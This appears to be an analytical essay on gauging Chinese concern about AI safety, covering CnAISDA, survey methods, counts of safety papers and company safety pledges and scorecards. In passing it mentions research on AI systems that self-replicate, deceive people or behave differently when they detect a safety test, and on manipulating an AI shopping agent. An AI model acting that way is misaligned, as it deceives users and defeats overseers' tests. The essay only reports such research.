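Zhou began speaking publicly about safety more recently, so judging researchers by how early they spoke would rate him lower, but his laboratory has one of the largest and best groups of safety researchers in China. An observer still has to read the laboratory's research to check how he describes it. Zhou presents its SafeWork project as a shift towards building safety in from the start, but Elmgren found that the training of the project's main model, SafeWork-R1, did not obviously differ from that of other advanced language models.

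### How outsiders worked out what CnAISDA is

CnAISDA is a useful case because its experts had spoken about catastrophic risk for years before it was founded. In June 2024 the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute at a BAAI conference, and several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically. Over the following months, groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to compete to become that institute, and several websites purported to represent it.

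Foreign researchers had very little information when the official version appeared. On 6 February 2025, five days before the launch event in Paris, DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) described a website that was only in English and had many broken links. The website listed eight institutions and ten experts but no director. The programme of Paris side events described CnAISDA as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute".

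DigiChina inferred the rest from small clues. The contact details suggested that Tsinghua was the organisational centre, and the speakers at the launch, who included Yao, Xue and CAICT's vice president Wei Liang, suggested who might lead CnAISDA. But an older website used the same Chinese name with a different English translation and did not name anyone. DigiChina could not tell whether CnAISDA would have a secretariat, and found no clear sign that it was a government office.

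The launch resolved only some of these questions. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, written by someone who attended several side events, called the announcement a major point of interest but described the Chinese government delegation as low-key. Fu Ying said that CnAISDA had government support but did not explain what this meant.

Singer and colleagues published the first detailed account of CnAISDA in June 2025, based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents. They concluded that it mainly represents China in talks with other countries' AI safety institutes. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not appear set up to test models itself, although some of its members already did so. They also wrote that the government might prefer a network because it could support several influential institutions without choosing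 one over the others.

They could not establish which part of the government backed CnAISDA, but suggested the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the powerful economic planning agency, as one possibility. Later in 2025, they reported in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that an NDRC official had publicly confirmed the government's backing. This made their guess more plausible but did not show who, if anyone, gives CnAISDA instructions. CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website.

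CnAISDA has since mostly hosted events. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, it held panels on subjects including risks from AI agents and technical verification (ways to check whether others are keeping an agreement). It also reissued a set of company safety commitments. On 18 July 2026, it organised a closed-door discussion in Shanghai on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people took part, including foreign science officials and members of British and American delegations, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

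Yao opened that meeting by naming misuse, long-term loss of control and "cognitive erosion" as the three main kinds of risk from frontier AI. He also presented new safety tests, but they came from a Tsinghua team. Another speaker, from Shanghai AI Lab, presented a way to grade how mature an organisation's safety work is. The meeting shows that CnAISDA can bring foreign officials together with people who do safety research. The account comes from one of the hosts and does not indicate whether CnAISDA now has its own staff or money.

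The experts therefore had some influence, but it was limited. They gained a recognised platform abroad. Some observers had expected a domestic body that would test models, because the party had called for an AI safety supervision system in July 2024. Such a body would be much stronger evidence that the experts had changed domestic policy.

### Surveys of researchers, students and the public

Statements by a few prominent scientists cannot show what most of their colleagues think, and good surveys of Chinese AI researchers are hard to find. In 2023 the Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence (CLAI), a Beijing organisation run by Zeng Yi, polled students and scholars in AI-related fields. It found that 76% thought "strong AI", roughly AI at or above human level, was achievable, though most did not expect it before 2050. AI has advanced rapidly in the years since, so these timelines are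 probably outdated.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) offers more recent but indirect evidence. Interviewees who knew Chinese research communities said that scepticism about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at an accelerating rate, was widespread there. One described Chinese companies as "very application oriented" and mainly interested in making money. These are outsiders' impressions of other people's views, and the paper treats its international comparisons as speculative. The impressions are still a reason not to treat Yao or Zeng as typical.

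Students are easier to survey. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, reported answers from 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, collected in April 2024 through online forums open only to current students. The table compares some of their results with CLAI's polling, which they also cite.

| Respondents | Question or proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,028 elite students | AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% agreed, 7.5% disagreed |
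| 1,028 elite students | The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3% agreed, 6.0% disagreed |
| 1,028 elite students | AI will be developed safely without US-China cooperation | 25.7% agreed, 60.7% disagreed |
| 1,028 elite students | Pause large-scale AI development worldwide for at least six months | 35.2% in favour, 43.3% against |
| CLAI's Chinese sample | Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 27.4% in favour |
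| CLAI's Chinese sample | Pause all large-model research for six months | 5.7% in favour |
| CLAI's Chinese sample | Make an ethics, safety and governance framework mandatory for large models used in social services | 90.8% in favour |

Respondents to the CLAI poll seem to have wanted rules for AI services much more than a halt to research. Zeng signed the pause letter, so he held a minority view in his own organisation's poll. Someone could use the same results to claim that almost nobody in China wants to restrain AI, or that almost everybody does.

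The students' answers about extreme risk also depended on the question. They ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, climate change and others. When asked whether AI could eventually threaten the human race, 17.3% expressed concern and 63.7% did not. But when Corvino and Li asked which AI risks concerned them most, existential risk received the second-highest number of first-choice votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. These answers can be consistent, because a student can think AI is unlikely to kill everyone and still consider that one of the worst things it could do.

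The summary in the Jamestown Foundation's version is missing the first digits of two figures, so it gives support for government regulation as 31% and the share who thought cooperation necessary as 7%. The main text gives 85.3% and 60.7%, and the summary of *Survey*, as posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, also gives 60.7%. Someone who read only the Jamestown summary would report weak support for two policies that most of the students favoured.

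These students may go on to influential jobs, but they do not represent the Chinese public. The usual source on public opinion is Stanford HAI's AI Index. Its *AI Index Report 2026* draws on several large surveys, including those by Ipsos and KPMG. According to Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, the report found that more than 85% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans.

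Asterisk argues that foreigners mistake some of this optimism for enthusiasm. During the 1990s, tens of millions of Chinese state workers lost their jobs, and many people learned to treat economic change as their last chance to keep up. Someone who fears being left behind by AI may still call it beneficial, much as people who disliked learning English thought it was good for them. A question about benefits and drawbacks cannot distinguish this fear from enthusiasm. It would help to ask separately whether people are excited, whether they are worried, and whether they feel they have a choice.

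Some comparisons rest on very little data. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) compares Germany and China. All of its Chinese respondents gave misuse of AI by criminals the highest risk rating, for a score of 100%, while AI surpassing human intelligence scored 40%. Such unanimity is unlikely in a large sample, so it is worth checking how many people rated each statement before quoting the scores as Chinese opinion.

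### When people are afraid to answer frankly

Chinese respondents may also hide their opinions. Corvino and Li paid student participants through WeChat, so the students had to submit their WeChat IDs even though their answers were meant to be anonymous. Corvino and Li thought the questions on regulation and US-China cooperation were the most politically sensitive. On both topics, most students gave the answer the government would prefer.

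That does not prove they were pretending. In a 2022 American poll, 82% of respondents also supported AI regulation. In a comment under *Survey* on the forum LessWrong, a co-author said the students they met seemed amused by the survey rather than worried, but called this only an impression.

Fear can bias answers in different directions as official policy changes. A cautious respondent might have played down doubts about AI while the state was mainly promoting it. Now that Xi has called for measures against loss of control, the same person might find it safer to express concern. But saying that the Chinese state cannot control AI would still be risky. A rise in reported worry after July 2026 could therefore reflect a change in what people feel able to say.

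A list experiment is one way to estimate how many people are hiding a view. Researchers divide respondents at random into two groups. One group sees a list of harmless statements, and the other sees the same list plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, never which ones. The calculation is simple:

estimated share who hold the sensitive view = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it

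Suppose 1,000 people are randomly split into two equal groups. People in the first group see four harmless statements and agree with 2.10 of them on average. People in the second group also see "I doubt that the authorities could control advanced AI" and agree with 2.45 statements on average. Because the split is random, both groups should agree with the harmless statements about equally often. The extra 0.35 therefore comes from the sensitive statement, which means about 35% of people agree with it. If only 20% say so when asked directly, about 15% hold the view but hide it.

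The method doesn't protect someone who agrees with all five statements, because that answer reveals that they agree with the sensitive one. Researchers therefore include an item that hardly anyone will choose. In *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2022) asked Chinese internet users how many of several groups they trusted. The groups included neighbours, the police, drug users and, for some respondents, the central government.

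In a 2018 survey of 1,602 people, 90.4% said they trusted the central government when asked directly, but the list experiment put the figure at 76.7%. The gap was smaller for local government, at 5.3 points. It was much larger for the removal of the presidential term limit, which 59.6% of those with an opinion supported when asked directly, compared with an estimated 37.0% in the list experiment. Observers therefore can't apply a standard correction to a Chinese poll on AI. Answers about whether chatbots are useful probably need little adjustment, while answers about trust in the state to control AI could need a lot.

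Other studies support the general finding, but their estimates of the gap vary. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* used four list experiments in China and found systematic bias in all of them. Nicholson and Huang cite earlier studies that put the gap for trust in national leaders or the central government at between 4 and 28 points. Fear may not explain the whole gap, since Nicholson and Huang found that people who adjust their behaviour to make a good impression overstated their trust in the central government more than others did.

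List experiments are also imprecise, because people's answers to the harmless statements add random variation. In the invented example, if the counts in each group had a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin of error would be about 12 points. A direct question to all 1,000 people would have a margin of about 2.5 points. Nicholson and Huang's estimate of 76.7% has a 95% interval from 56.3% to 97.0%, which includes the 90.4% who expressed trust when asked directly. Researchers who want to measure hidden doubts about AI would need a much larger sample than Corvino and Li had and a survey company willing to ask the question.

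## Counting Chinese safety research

Some observers use the number of Chinese papers on AI safety as evidence of concern, because papers are easier to count than hidden opinions and writing one takes far more effort than answering a survey. In August 2024, a Carnegie Endowment article cited the growing number of research papers, along with public statements and government documents, as a reason to think that China shared Western worries about catastrophic risks. Concordia AI keeps a public database of Chinese AI safety papers, but its totals depend heavily on a few rules about what to count.

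### Concordia's rules

In the May 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia explains its method, which amounts to five steps:

1. Collect safety-related preprints and published papers to which Chinese authors made a substantial contribution.
2. Keep only those that study frontier models, including AI models for scientific research.
3. Sort the papers by research direction.
4. Record the last two or three authors of each paper, known as "anchor authors".
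5. Call a research group "key" if at least one of its members is an anchor author on at least three of the papers.

Concordia bases its research directions on the work of Dan Hendrycks, an American safety researcher. Alignment covers ways to control how AI systems tend to behave, and robustness covers their resistance to attacks and other disturbances. Systemic safety covers wider dangers, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of science. Monitoring includes interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside a model, and tests for dangerous abilities. In the 2024 edition, alignment had the most papers.

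The anchor-author rule relies on a custom in machine learning, where the senior researcher who guided a project is usually listed near the end of the author list. Whether Concordia counts the last two names or the last three can change which groups qualify as key. If a professor is the last author on two papers and third from last on another, the professor's group qualifies with three anchor authors per paper but not with two. On a paper with only three authors, counting three would also make the student who ran the experiments an anchor author.

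### From 6 papers a month to a reported 50 or 60

Concordia has published two overlapping sets of monthly averages. The latest figure comes from Nathan Labenz of The Cognitive Revolution, who read it from Concordia's website in the summer of 2026.

| Period | Papers per month | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months to about October 2023 | 6 | Concordia, May 2024 |
| Six months to about April 2024 | Nearly 15 | Concordia, May 2024 |
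| 2023, from April | About 7 | Concordia, review of 2024 |
| 2024, to mid-December | 18 | Concordia, review of 2024 |
| Mid-2026 | 50 to 60 | Labenz, from Concordia's website |

The two sets of averages are consistent. The database starts in April 2023, so 7 papers a month means about 63 by the end of that year. About 42 of these appeared in the first seven months, at 6 a month, which leaves about 21 for November and December. The half-year to April 2024 had nearly 90 papers, so January to April 2024 must have averaged about 17 a month, close to the 18 that Concordia AI later gave for all of 2024. These figures are rounded, but they suggest that output rose sharply around the turn of the year and then stayed level.

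Concordia noted that output was steady during 2024 and suggested that interest might have levelled off after the surge that followed ChatGPT. It expected research to continue at a similar pace in 2025, and perhaps to speed up if topics like AI agents drew more attention. If Labenz's figure is right, output has since roughly tripled, so any plateau was temporary.

Labenz also says that output has grown more than tenfold since 2023, from "just a couple papers a month". Concordia's average for 2023 implies seven- to ninefold growth. Labenz may have been looking at the earliest months, when totals were lowest. The lower estimate is safer to quote because its baseline is a nine-month average.

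Some of the growth could also come from how Concordia defines a frontier model. In 2024 it gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as examples of frontier models and GPT-3 as an example of one below the frontier. Chinese companies now give away models far more capable than GPT-3.5. If Concordia kept its old standard, almost any study of a current language model would count, including many by small university groups that could not have worked on a frontier model in 2023. If it raised the standard, the 2026 total would leave out papers that would have counted in 2024. Anyone reporting a growth rate should first check which standard applies to each year.

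### Why the number of key groups fell and then doubled

When Concordia began in May 2024 to require three papers within about a year, its list of key groups fell from 13 to 11, although monthly output had more than doubled. Concordia removed five groups that had published too little since 2023. It also merged two groups at Tsinghua University, because Huang Minlie led the relevant work at both, and added four new ones:

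13 − 5 − 1 + 4 = 11

A headline saying that the number of leading Chinese safety groups had fallen by 15% would have been arithmetically correct but misleading about what was happening. The merger itself lowered the count, since the list would otherwise have had 12 groups.

The list grew to 24 groups by December 2024, although monthly output held steady. The number of company laboratories on the list rose from two to five, but most of the new groups were at universities. Concordia thought the growth could mean that more Chinese researchers were making frontier safety a main focus.

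Another possible explanation is that groups had more time to reach three papers. The database covered about 13 months in May 2024 and more than 20 by December. In its review of 2024, Concordia repeats the three-paper rule without a time limit and refers readers to the database's guide for details. A professor who guides one safety paper every six months would have two papers after 13 months and three after 20, so the group would become "key" without publishing any faster. If Concordia counted only the latest 12 months each time, this explanation fails and the growth is much more impressive.

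In an October 2025 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Brian Tse put the number of groups at around 31. He described them as having published "a few papers on AI safety", which may or may not be the same threshold. The top five cities were Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong. Including Hong Kong in one year's count but not another's would make the number of groups appear to change even if it hadn't.

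### Work that the database misses

Concordia restricts the database to frontier models to give it a clear boundary, and acknowledges that this excludes many relevant papers on smaller models. The effect is strongest in interpretability, where researchers often study small models because their inner workings are easier to trace. In 2024 Concordia described Chinese interpretability research on frontier models as relatively lacking, and attributed this partly to the focus on smaller models. A reader who saw only the percentages could conclude that Chinese researchers had little interest in how models work.

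Counts that leave out work published only in Chinese probably miss little technical research. Tse said that most of the technical papers exist only in English, sometimes with a summary in a Chinese blog post, because leading international conferences carry more prestige than Chinese journals.

Some research never becomes a paper. At an event around the World AI Conference in July 2026, Labenz saw a presentation on confining a model's hazardous abilities to particular components, which a developer could then switch off or remove. Neither he nor the people who prepared his show notes could find a published version. Companies may also keep safety work private, especially if it describes weaknesses in products they sell.

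The database also counts a major result and a minor variation on an old method as one paper each. Concordia tried to judge quality by looking at the anchor authors' careers. Eight of the 11 groups in May 2024 had an anchor author who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or who was on a Stanford list of the most cited 2% of scientists in their field. Concordia calls these measures incomplete and lagging. They also mostly reflect work on other subjects, and a distinguished professor can put their name to a weak safety paper.

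Outside assessments of particular papers are more useful. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, listed a paper by ByteDance's Responsible AI team among the best machine-learning safety papers of 2023. The paper was about unlearning, or making a trained model forget selected information. But one such paper does not show how good the other 60 or so from that year were. To judge those, specialists would have to grade a random sample without knowing which country each paper came from.

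### Turning a count into a share

AI research has grown quickly almost everywhere, so a rising number of Chinese safety papers may only show that China is keeping up. An observer can allow for this by calculating China's share:

China's share = Chinese papers on AI safety ÷ all papers on AI safety worldwide

A different share is more relevant to concern, because it shows how much of their effort Chinese researchers devote to safety:

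safety's share = Chinese papers on AI safety ÷ all Chinese papers on AI

The two can move differently. The example below uses Concordia's average for 2024 and a figure within Labenz's range for 2026, but the other totals are invented. The last two rows count only papers on frontier models, to match Concordia's database.

| | 2024 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese safety papers per month | 18 | 54 |
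| Safety papers worldwide (invented) | 90 | 270 |
| China's share of safety papers | 20% | 20% |
| All Chinese papers on frontier models (invented) | 600 | 2,400 |
| Safety's share of those papers | 3% | 2.25% |

China's output of safety research could triple while its share of the world total stayed at 20%, because output elsewhere had also tripled. Over the same period, safety could become a smaller part of Chinese work on frontier models. All three statements would be true, so an observer could cite whichever suited their argument.

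Concordia has used shares itself, though for conference forums rather than papers. At the World AI Conference, forums on AI safety and governance rose from 10 out of 133 in 2023 to 15 out of 107 in 2024. The raw count understates this change because the conference held fewer forums overall. The count grew by half, but the share nearly doubled, from 7.5% to 14%. Shares are of little use when the totals are tiny. The World Internet Conference, for example, went from one AI forum, which was not on safety, to four, two of which were.

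Labenz gives a figure of 50 to 60 papers a month for China but no comparable figure for the United States. He asked AI chatbots, which put output from the United States, or the English-speaking world, at somewhere between 50 and a few hundred. He concluded that American output was higher, but not ten times higher. If China produces 55 papers a month, its share of the two countries' combined output is 52% if the United States produces 50 and 15% if it produces 300, so the estimate doesn't show which country produces more. Labenz presents it as a rough comparison and admits that counting papers is not a very good measure.

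### Assigning papers to countries

A fair comparison would apply the same rules to every country, as bibliometric counts are designed to do. Typically, software searches large databases of publications for papers on a subject, using their wording or citations, then assigns them to countries by their authors' institutions. This method can cover millions of papers, whereas Concordia's database had roughly 130 in May 2024, judging by its monthly averages.

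The two methods should give very different totals. A bibliometric count of AI safety might include work on image classifiers, small language models and older methods of detecting fakes, most of which Concordia leaves out. It could include hundreds of Chinese papers a month in a year when Concordia found 18, and both counts could be correct. Software can also misclassify a paper about using AI to prevent mining accidents as one about the dangers of AI. Concordia's narrower selection is better for following work on frontier risks in China, but calculating China's share of world output would require applying the same selection to other countries.

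Joint papers also complicate the count. Suppose the United States and China together produce 100 safety papers, of which 60 have only American authors, 20 have only Chinese authors and 20 have both.

| Treatment of joint papers | China | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Give each country half a paper | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Count them in full for both | 40 | 80 | 120 |

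China's total doubles from the first row to the last, although the papers are the same. Under Concordia's requirement of a "substantial contribution", the total would be between 20 and 40, depending on how the person compiling the database judged each joint paper.

Papers written with foreign researchers are too important to leave out of the count. Tse recalled one study that found China was Britain's most common partner on AI papers, and another, of more than five million AI papers, that found joint American and Chinese work more novel and influential than what either country produced alone. Concordia also singled out three 2024 papers on the risks of using AI in science as strong examples of international collaboration. But if an American professor proposed the project and a Chinese student ran the experiments, the paper is weak evidence that the subject worries people in China.

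An institution's nationality can be misleading too. Concordia's key groups in 2024 included one at Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and ByteDance's Responsible AI team. Concordia left the ByteDance team off its map of groups by city because researchers based in the United States had done the relevant work. Including both groups is defensible in a survey of Chinese research, but someone asking how scientists living in China see AI risk should probably keep the Microsoft group and drop ByteDance's US-based staff.

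### Papers as evidence of concern

Even a fairly small number of papers disproves the claim that nobody in China works on advanced AI risks. Labenz names Chinese papers on AI systems that copy themselves, deceive people or behave differently when they detect a safety test. Most of the key groups in 2024 were at universities, and some were at state-backed laboratories, so the authorities evidently tolerate research on these subjects. But Labenz chose his examples partly to show how closely Chinese work resembles American work, so they do not show what a typical paper is about.

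Concordia's research directions mostly group papers by method or type of problem, not by the harm the research is meant to prevent. The 2024 survey includes a Tianjin University test for signs of power-seeking in language models, a Shanghai AI Lab test of whether models respect Chinese values such as harmony, and a study by Peking University and WeChat researchers of hidden flaws that let an attacker manipulate an AI shopping agent. Each counts as one paper, but only the Tianjin test is clearly about AI escaping human control. Making a chatbot harder to manipulate can help a company stop it from explaining how to make a weapon, but also from discussing a banned political subject.

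A count by type of harm would therefore be much better evidence of concern. Two people could read a random sample of papers from each year and record what danger, if any, the authors give as their reason for the work. Searching titles is quicker but less informative. Concordia found 17 papers from 2024 with "agent" in the title, or about one in 12, which shows that the subject was popular but not why the authors chose it.

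Authors may also have personal motives, including the wish to look farsighted, which Elmgren mentions in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* He thinks this motive is more likely when an author's involvement is recent and superficial. By that test, the many papers added since 2024 are weaker evidence of conviction than a smaller number from groups that have worked on safety since 2023. Younger researchers also need publications, so they have good reason to choose a subject that is popular at international conferences, whether or not it worries them.

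Researchers can also take safety seriously without sharing the fears common in Western AI safety circles. Labenz asked a Chinese professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues compared estimates of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe. The professor said they didn't, and wondered whether Americans really did. This is only one conversation, but it is a reason not to count each safety paper as support for a particular view of extinction risk.

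Papers are also weak evidence about companies and officials. University researchers can publish dozens of studies a month while developers, as The Indian Express reported, release most models without published safety results. A professor's paper on loss of control doesn't mean that the Cyberspace Administration of China has read it, let alone that it will require anything of developers.

Jobs and funding would show more about commitment than paper counts do. ChinaTalk expects technical safety research in China to keep growing, but says there is almost no career path outside underfunded doctoral study and a handful of posts. A student could contribute to three safety papers and then take an ordinary job at a technology company, and the database would record only the papers. There are signs of new funding. In July 2026 Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua's College of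 AI, which plans to host foreign researchers and pay for its students to work at similar centres abroad. He was told that the money came from neither the government nor the university, and guessed that it was philanthropic. An observer could check how many of the students named on papers from 2024 still work on safety two years later. If most have left, the rise in papers may be due more to a steady supply of new students than to a growing profession.

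## Checking company pledges against rules and model tests

Signing a safety pledge costs a company much less than running a safety programme, so observers check pledges against the rules a company must obey and the way its models behave. The most important Chinese pledge is the AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺), which 17 companies signed on 24 December 2024. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT, launched the commitments.

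Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* lists six promises the companies made: to fund safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data, secure software and hardware, become more open to outside oversight, and research frontier safety. The tests were to include red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

Nobody can enforce these promises, but CAICT asked the companies to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying them out, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. It also referred them to two American examples, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describe the dangerous abilities each developer tests for and how it would respond. Concordia AI took the request as a sign that CAICT was serious. The answers would be good evidence of compliance, but they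 were meant for CAICT, a state think tank compiling best practices, and not for the public.

Companies renewed the commitments at the World AI Conference in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was absent from this second round. The company may have objected to something in the new version or just not taken part.

### Singer's and Colville's readings

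In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) treats the pledge as evidence that developers in both countries see a need for similar safeguards. He compares it with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading developers made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The organisers had approached several Chinese companies, but only Zhipu signed at the summit.

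Singer found that the two documents contain similar promises on red-teaming, openness about what models can do, and internal organisation. Some of the wording was identical, and he thinks the Seoul document directly inspired the Chinese one. He argues that policy ideas gain legitimacy in China when people can trace them to Chinese roots, so a domestic version may prepare the way for an international one. In 2023, for example, China launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley declaration at the British AI summit.

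He also expects the pledge to influence regulation. In 2019 and 2020, working groups of the same industry alliance made recommendations and drew up a joint pledge on self-discipline. Singer says the recommendations became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

But Singer also notes that the Seoul commitments centre on red lines, meaning levels of risk that a model should not cross, and on what a company will do if a model crosses one. The Chinese pledge places more emphasis on securing data and critical infrastructure, and it specifically mentions open-source models. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive to a government that wanted AI to boost the economy. The omission of red lines weakens his comparison, because they are the part of the Seoul commitments most likely to stop a release. Without them, a company could set up a safety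 team, run every test and publish the results, but never say which result would make it hold a model back.

Alex Colville, who wrote China Media Project's reply to Singer, looked instead at a standard for generative AI services that the CAC released in March 2025 and that took effect that November. By his account, developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every content type and language the service offers, and update it at least once a month. The questions cover 31 "main safety and security risks". The list begins with violations of "core socialist values", including "undermining national unity and social stability".

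Ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge contributed to the standard, which had been in preparation since at least February 2024. Colville concludes that they knew what the state meant by safety testing when they promised to do it. He thinks the standard is probably a fair guide to how China mainly understands the pledge.

Colville acknowledges that some of the 31 risks match international standards and that the required procedures also protect ordinary users. A risk's position on the list suggests its priority but not how many questions a company asks about it. Spread evenly, the minimum of 2,000 questions would give each risk about 65. But a company could write many more about politics, or about fraud and discrimination, and outsiders couldn't tell without seeing its question bank.

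The closest substitute is a set of sample questions marketed as a supplement to the standard and partly created by a key body in drafting it. According to Colville, these questions treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as harmful to national unity. Similarly, the *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC), describes a study by two other organisations which found that political requirements had become increasingly embedded in China's technical standards for generative AI.

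The two readings are compatible, because Singer describes what companies promised, Colville describes what the state makes them do, and *anquan* covers both. The pledge also came through CAICT, not the CAC. CAICT would have had little reason to refer companies to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks if it had been interested only in political content.

Each argument goes too far at one point. The pledge puts so little weight on red lines that it is weak evidence for Singer's "surprising consensus". Colville assumes that companies interpret a voluntary promise mainly through a compulsory standard. A safety team might test for political content because it has to and for dangerous abilities because its engineers are worried. But if the team is short of staff, the tests required for a launch will probably come first. The practical question is therefore how much companies do about dangers that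 the regulator doesn't check for.

### Who has published a safety framework

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because the signatories agreed to publish their safety frameworks. Sixteen companies signed at the summit and four joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in December 2025:

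- Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI
- Cohere of Canada, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Naver of South Korea

None of the 12 companies with a framework is Chinese, although Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories to the commitments by early 2025. If all 12 are signatories, then 12 of the 17 non-Chinese signatories have a framework and none of the three Chinese ones do. AI Frontiers reported in October 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments and that compliance elsewhere was "patchy". Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral still had no framework by 3 June 2026, the cut-off date for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit.

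The closest Chinese equivalent comes from outside the companies. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, along with an analysis of the risks from Chinese and foreign models. The framework shows that Chinese researchers can write such a document, but it doesn't commit Alibaba or DeepSeek to anything.

A company may also publish a framework and not keep to it. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and reviewers found that xAI had no procedure tying release decisions to crossed thresholds. Outsiders could spot these weaknesses because the companies had published their frameworks.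 Z.ai's internal rules may be stricter or looser than any of these, but outsiders can't tell if it relaxes them.

The December 2024 pledge didn't require companies to publish a framework, so it needs a separate check. The table compares its promises with the public evidence available by October 2026.

| Promise | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Safety teams | Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute credited Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud with dedicated teams; ByteDance has a new safety department |
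| Rigorous testing | Few model releases come with published results |
| Data and infrastructure security | Little that outsiders can verify |
| Transparency and oversight | Z.ai answered the institute's survey; Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not |
| Frontier safety research | Some, including Alibaba research on using debate between models to help a weaker model supervise a stronger one |

The main evidence on testing is SemiAnalysis's finding that 3.6% of Chinese releases had published safety results. The gap looks especially wide in biology. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Remler (2026) found no Chinese technical paper on a model that mentioned testing for biological risks, although Chinese regulations nominally require safeguards against them. But reviewers for the Future of Life Institute credited Alibaba Cloud with being more open than its peers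 about its models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions.

Companies have also taken steps since the institute stopped collecting evidence. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported a staged release of Z.ai's model GLM-5.3, and in October it reported measures to curb cyber offence in Moonshot's model Kimi. A staged release is better evidence than another signed pledge, because the company gives up some users or publicity while it waits. The evidence would be stronger if Z.ai said what it was checking at each stage and what would have made it stop.

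### How a scorecard treats a company that reports to a regulator

The AI Safety Index is the best-known attempt to grade companies on this kind of evidence. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. They relied on public documents, news reports, tests of models and a survey of the companies. The institute averaged the experts' grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

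| Company | Overall score | Current harms | Risk assessment | Published framework | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D- | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C- | F | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C- | F | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | Yes | No |
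| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | F | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No | No |

The numbers are safer to quote than the overall letter grades, because the institute gives OpenAI a C in its results table and a C+ in the text. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In the previous edition, from late 2025, Z.ai and DeepSeek each received a D.

An index like this can mark down Chinese companies for reporting to a regulator instead of the public. Remler writes that the CAC requires a filing and a security assessment before launch, and that the rules also give the authorities access to training data and the model's parameters. The CAC may therefore know a great deal about a model that looks undocumented to a foreign reviewer.

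The Future of Life Institute gave both Chinese companies it assessed failing grades in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), but cautioned that it was scoring norms such as self-governance and information-sharing that are "far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture". It also noted that China already had regulations for advanced AI.

Some of the indicators fit Chinese companies badly. In the 2026 edition, the information-sharing area includes reporting to a G7 process on AI, signing the European Union's code of practice and answering the institute's own survey. It also includes endorsing an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. A Chinese company could have excellent safeguards and do none of these things. China isn't a member of the G7, and a company with few European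 customers has little reason to sign a European code.

Reviewers can only give credit for safeguards they can see. The Future of Life Institute admits that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. But if reviewers assumed that DeepSeek had good private safeguards, they would have to assume the same of Mistral and xAI, and companies would have less reason to publish anything. Customers and foreign governments also can't rely on test results that only the CAC has seen.

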